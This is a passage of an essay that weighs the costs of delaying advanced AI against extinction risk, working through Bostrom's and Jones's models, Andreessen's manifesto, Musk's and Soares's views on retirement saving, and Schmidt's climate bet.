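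In Bostrom's model, the best policy is usually to launch soon after good test results and keep working after bad ones. This does better than fixing a date in advance, but only if decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans when a test fails.

### Counting the lives that delay costs

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003) had weighed delay against danger in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With ten trillion stars and ten billion people around each, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or slow down technology only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the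 risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay.

That conclusion depends on counting everyone who might ever live. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to hurry, because those people may die of old age before the technology that could save them arrives. Bostrom thought such a person would have to weigh this danger against that of a catastrophe, and he did not say which was greater.

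Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto emphasises only the harm of delay. He claimed that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", in a passage quoted by the news site 404 Media. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reproduces his examples, which include car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He also lists "existential risk" as one of the names for what he considers a campaign against technology and life.

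Some delays do lead to deaths, such as withholding a system that finds cancers earlier than doctors can. But Andreessen's claim that any delay does so is too strong, since a limit on training the largest general models need not keep driverless cars off the road. He also needs to count the people who might die if AI is developed too hastily.

A rough calculation can include both the deaths during a delay and the risk of extinction. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. On the assumption most generous to Andreessen, superintelligence would end all of those deaths at once, so a year's delay would result in the deaths of about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people now alive. The delay would still save more of them than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. For a wait of 90 days, the upper end of what Amodei proposed in November, the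 threshold is about 0.18 points. Andreessen would have to prove that a delay would reduce the risk by less than its threshold. Nobody has measured the reduction for either delay, so the calculation doesn't settle the matter.

### Jones's trade-off between growth and survival

In the 2023 paper, which came before his model of safety spending, Jones asked how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate *g* and brings a chance *δ* of extinction. The society should continue until

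*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*.

Here *c* is consumption per person, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. If AI brings yearly growth *g* of 10% and a yearly risk *δ* of 1%, *g* / *δ* is 10, and people should keep using it until they are so rich that *v* has risen from 6 to 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so they should stop at once. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

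How long it takes *v* to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People should then stop once they are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

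Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for each of four possible rewards. In two of them, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
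|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk, because the model caps well-being however rich a person becomes. An average American's well-being is 6 on the model's scale, and the maximum is 7. A jump from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of that gain without AI, so it halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

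The model puts no such ceiling on the value of longer life. A second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from a discount for coming later, whereas a second million dollars a year is worth much less than the first. With *γ* at 2, doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, while replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%. On these figures, forecasts about medicine justify taking risks more strongly than other abundance forecasts do.

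Jones acknowledges that the model has some important omissions. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. It also does not let society wait while researchers make AI safer. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to consider pauses. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that some pauses are worthwhile.

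### When to launch a superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper relies on longer life even more than Jones's does. It considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. It assumes that if a superintelligence is launched successfully, their yearly risk of death will fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases average life expectancy as long as

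(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

On this measure, any risk below about 97% is worth taking. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have dangerous surgery.

The acceptable risk remains high even if one doubts the forecast of such long lives. If a successful superintelligence had only a 10% chance of providing them and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years, and people should accept a risk of up to 77%. If it added 20 years to everyone's life instead, the limit would be 33%.

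People could also launch later, after more safety research. If this research lowers the risk by the same proportion each year, they should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

In this formula, *m*₀ is the current yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast the risk falls. The table shows the formula's results for a system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

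| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Length of wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Even after the nine-year wait, the launch has a 19% chance of killing everyone, which would be hard to defend to voters.

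Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Most people wouldn't toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and allowing for this caution generally lengthens the wait. So does giving less weight to years in the distant future, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

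He doesn't claim that this justifies any particular policy. A pause could move development to less scrupulous countries or into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. It could also come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause later when it would help.

The case for hurrying weakens if people can live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. If less powerful AI speeds up medicine as much as some abundance forecasters claim, it could remove much of the reason to rush towards something more dangerous.

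### Whose lives are in the calculation

*Astronomical Waste* favours safety because it counts everyone who could ever live. The 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours speed because it considers only people now alive. Bostrom hasn't clearly changed his mind. In a note on the forum version of the 2026 paper, he says he had planned to analyse future generations as well, but left them out because the paper was getting too long. A government that used the 97% figure without accounting for future generations would be assuming that the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

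Jones counts future generations but gives them less weight than the living. Increasing their weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all those generations would live longer. *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 paper, instead favours caution for the sake of future generations, because it considers a different choice. It assumes that a cautious society still gets the longer lives, only later, so future generations lose little by waiting, whereas a society that turns AI down in Jones's model never gets them. Jones's 90% figure therefore doesn't count against a temporary pause.

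Averages also hide conflicts among people alive today. If superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, a young person with 60 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 25%, and an old person with five years left should accept up to 80%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, finds that kind of argument for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He and Bostrom disagree partly about how likely AI is to kill people, which Bostrom's model takes as given.

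Jones likewise finds that poor people have more to gain from a gamble on growth. But both results assume that the benefits reach them. The gamble is a bad one for a poor person who bears the same risk of extinction as everyone else but receives little of the new wealth.

### Relying on abundance for pensions and jobs

In January 2026 Elon Musk told a podcast audience, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." According to the trade publication HousingWire, he said saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we said are true". Those things included his predictions that by 2030 AI would surpass "the intelligence of all humans combined", and that eventually everyone would have a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*).

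Only the second prediction, if it came true, would replace a pension. AI could become more intelligent than all of humanity while its owners kept most of the profits, so the claim should have said "all" instead of "any".

If Musk's advice not to save is wrong, the cost falls on the people who followed it, not on Musk, who is a billionaire. Someone who saves $5,000 a year for 20 years, at a return of 4% after inflation, ends up with about $149,000. If shared abundance arrives, that person has given up some holidays or a newer car for nothing. If it arrives late or isn't shared, someone who didn't save is about $149,000 poorer in old age. Many people already have little to fall back on. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses.

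Saving could become more important if abundance is not shared. If AI shifts income from wages to the owners of companies, many workers may benefit only through a pension fund that holds shares.

Musk's remarks about jobs have the same gap. He said that, apart from physical work, AI "can do probably half or more of those jobs right now", and he expects office jobs to go first. He has also warned that a high universal income could come with social unrest. If he is right, people may lose their wages before the new income exists, and someone laid off in 2027 can't pay rent with money promised for the 2040s. His forecast is a better argument for strengthening unemployment insurance than for doing without it. If abundance comes early, a government can wind down the insurance at little cost.

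### Betting the climate on AI

Eric Schmidt made a similar argument about energy in October 2024, when an interviewer asked whether AI's demand for power was compatible with climate targets. According to ITPro, he replied, "We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway," and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang also suggested in October 2026 that AI might solve the climate crisis.

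Schmidt may be right that countries will miss their targets, but limiting emissions would still help, because missing a target by a little does less damage than missing it by a lot. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, notes that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. Schmidt would therefore gain if AI grew without limits, even if it never solved climate change.

Much of the evidence that AI will help the climate is weak. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for environmental campaigners, examined prominent claims about AI's climate benefits. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Most were about older, specialised kinds of AI that use far less energy than chatbots do. The campaigners have a cause to promote, and a poorly supported claim can still be true. AI can also raise emissions by helping oil companies find and pump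 more oil. Roberts (2026), in *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*, discusses a new paper that puts the net effect at up to 1.8 billion tons a year, roughly 5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. Roberts questions both the model and the accounting behind that estimate.

If AI makes clean energy very cheap in the 2030s, countries that built wind farms in the 2020s will have spent more than they needed to. If it doesn't, the extra carbon dioxide from countries that waited will warm the planet for centuries. The people who lose most will be farmers and residents of hot, poor countries, who have little say in how much power data centres use. Damage builds up while countries postpone climate policy, as it does while they wait for evidence about AI. Even a technical solution could come too late because, as Jacobin points out, politics may not change as fast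 as technology.

### Saving for a future that may not come

Nate Soares has reached the same conclusion about retirement as Musk, but because he expects catastrophe rather than abundance. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, quotes him: "I do not save for retirement right now." (A 401(k) is an American workplace retirement account.) Asked whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point".

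Extinction risk makes saving less attractive, but only a very high risk makes it pointless. At 4% a year after inflation, a dollar grows to $3.24 in 30 years. With a 50% chance of being alive to spend it, the saver's expected amount is $1.62. That amount falls below the original dollar only if the chance of survival is less than 31%. Soares may well put his chance of living another 30 years below that, in which case his choice is consistent with his beliefs. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% for the next decade, and expects little further risk after that, should save almost as much as before. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether to invest in a pension at those odds, and points out that humanity would still have an almost 90% chance of surviving.

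People who expect AI to bring either catastrophe or abundance still need to save for retirement. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to extinction, 30% to shared abundance and 50% to a future in which retired people still need money. If a dollar saved today is worth $3.24 in the last case and nothing in the other two, it is worth $1.62 on average.

If Soares is wrong, he will bear most of the loss, and he knew that when he made his choice. He told the interviewer that he doesn't think extinction is inevitable and that he does everything he can to prevent it. A government that stopped funding pensions because its ministers expected extinction would be taking the same risk with other people's money. If the ministers were wrong, people who never shared their forecast would grow old without a pension.
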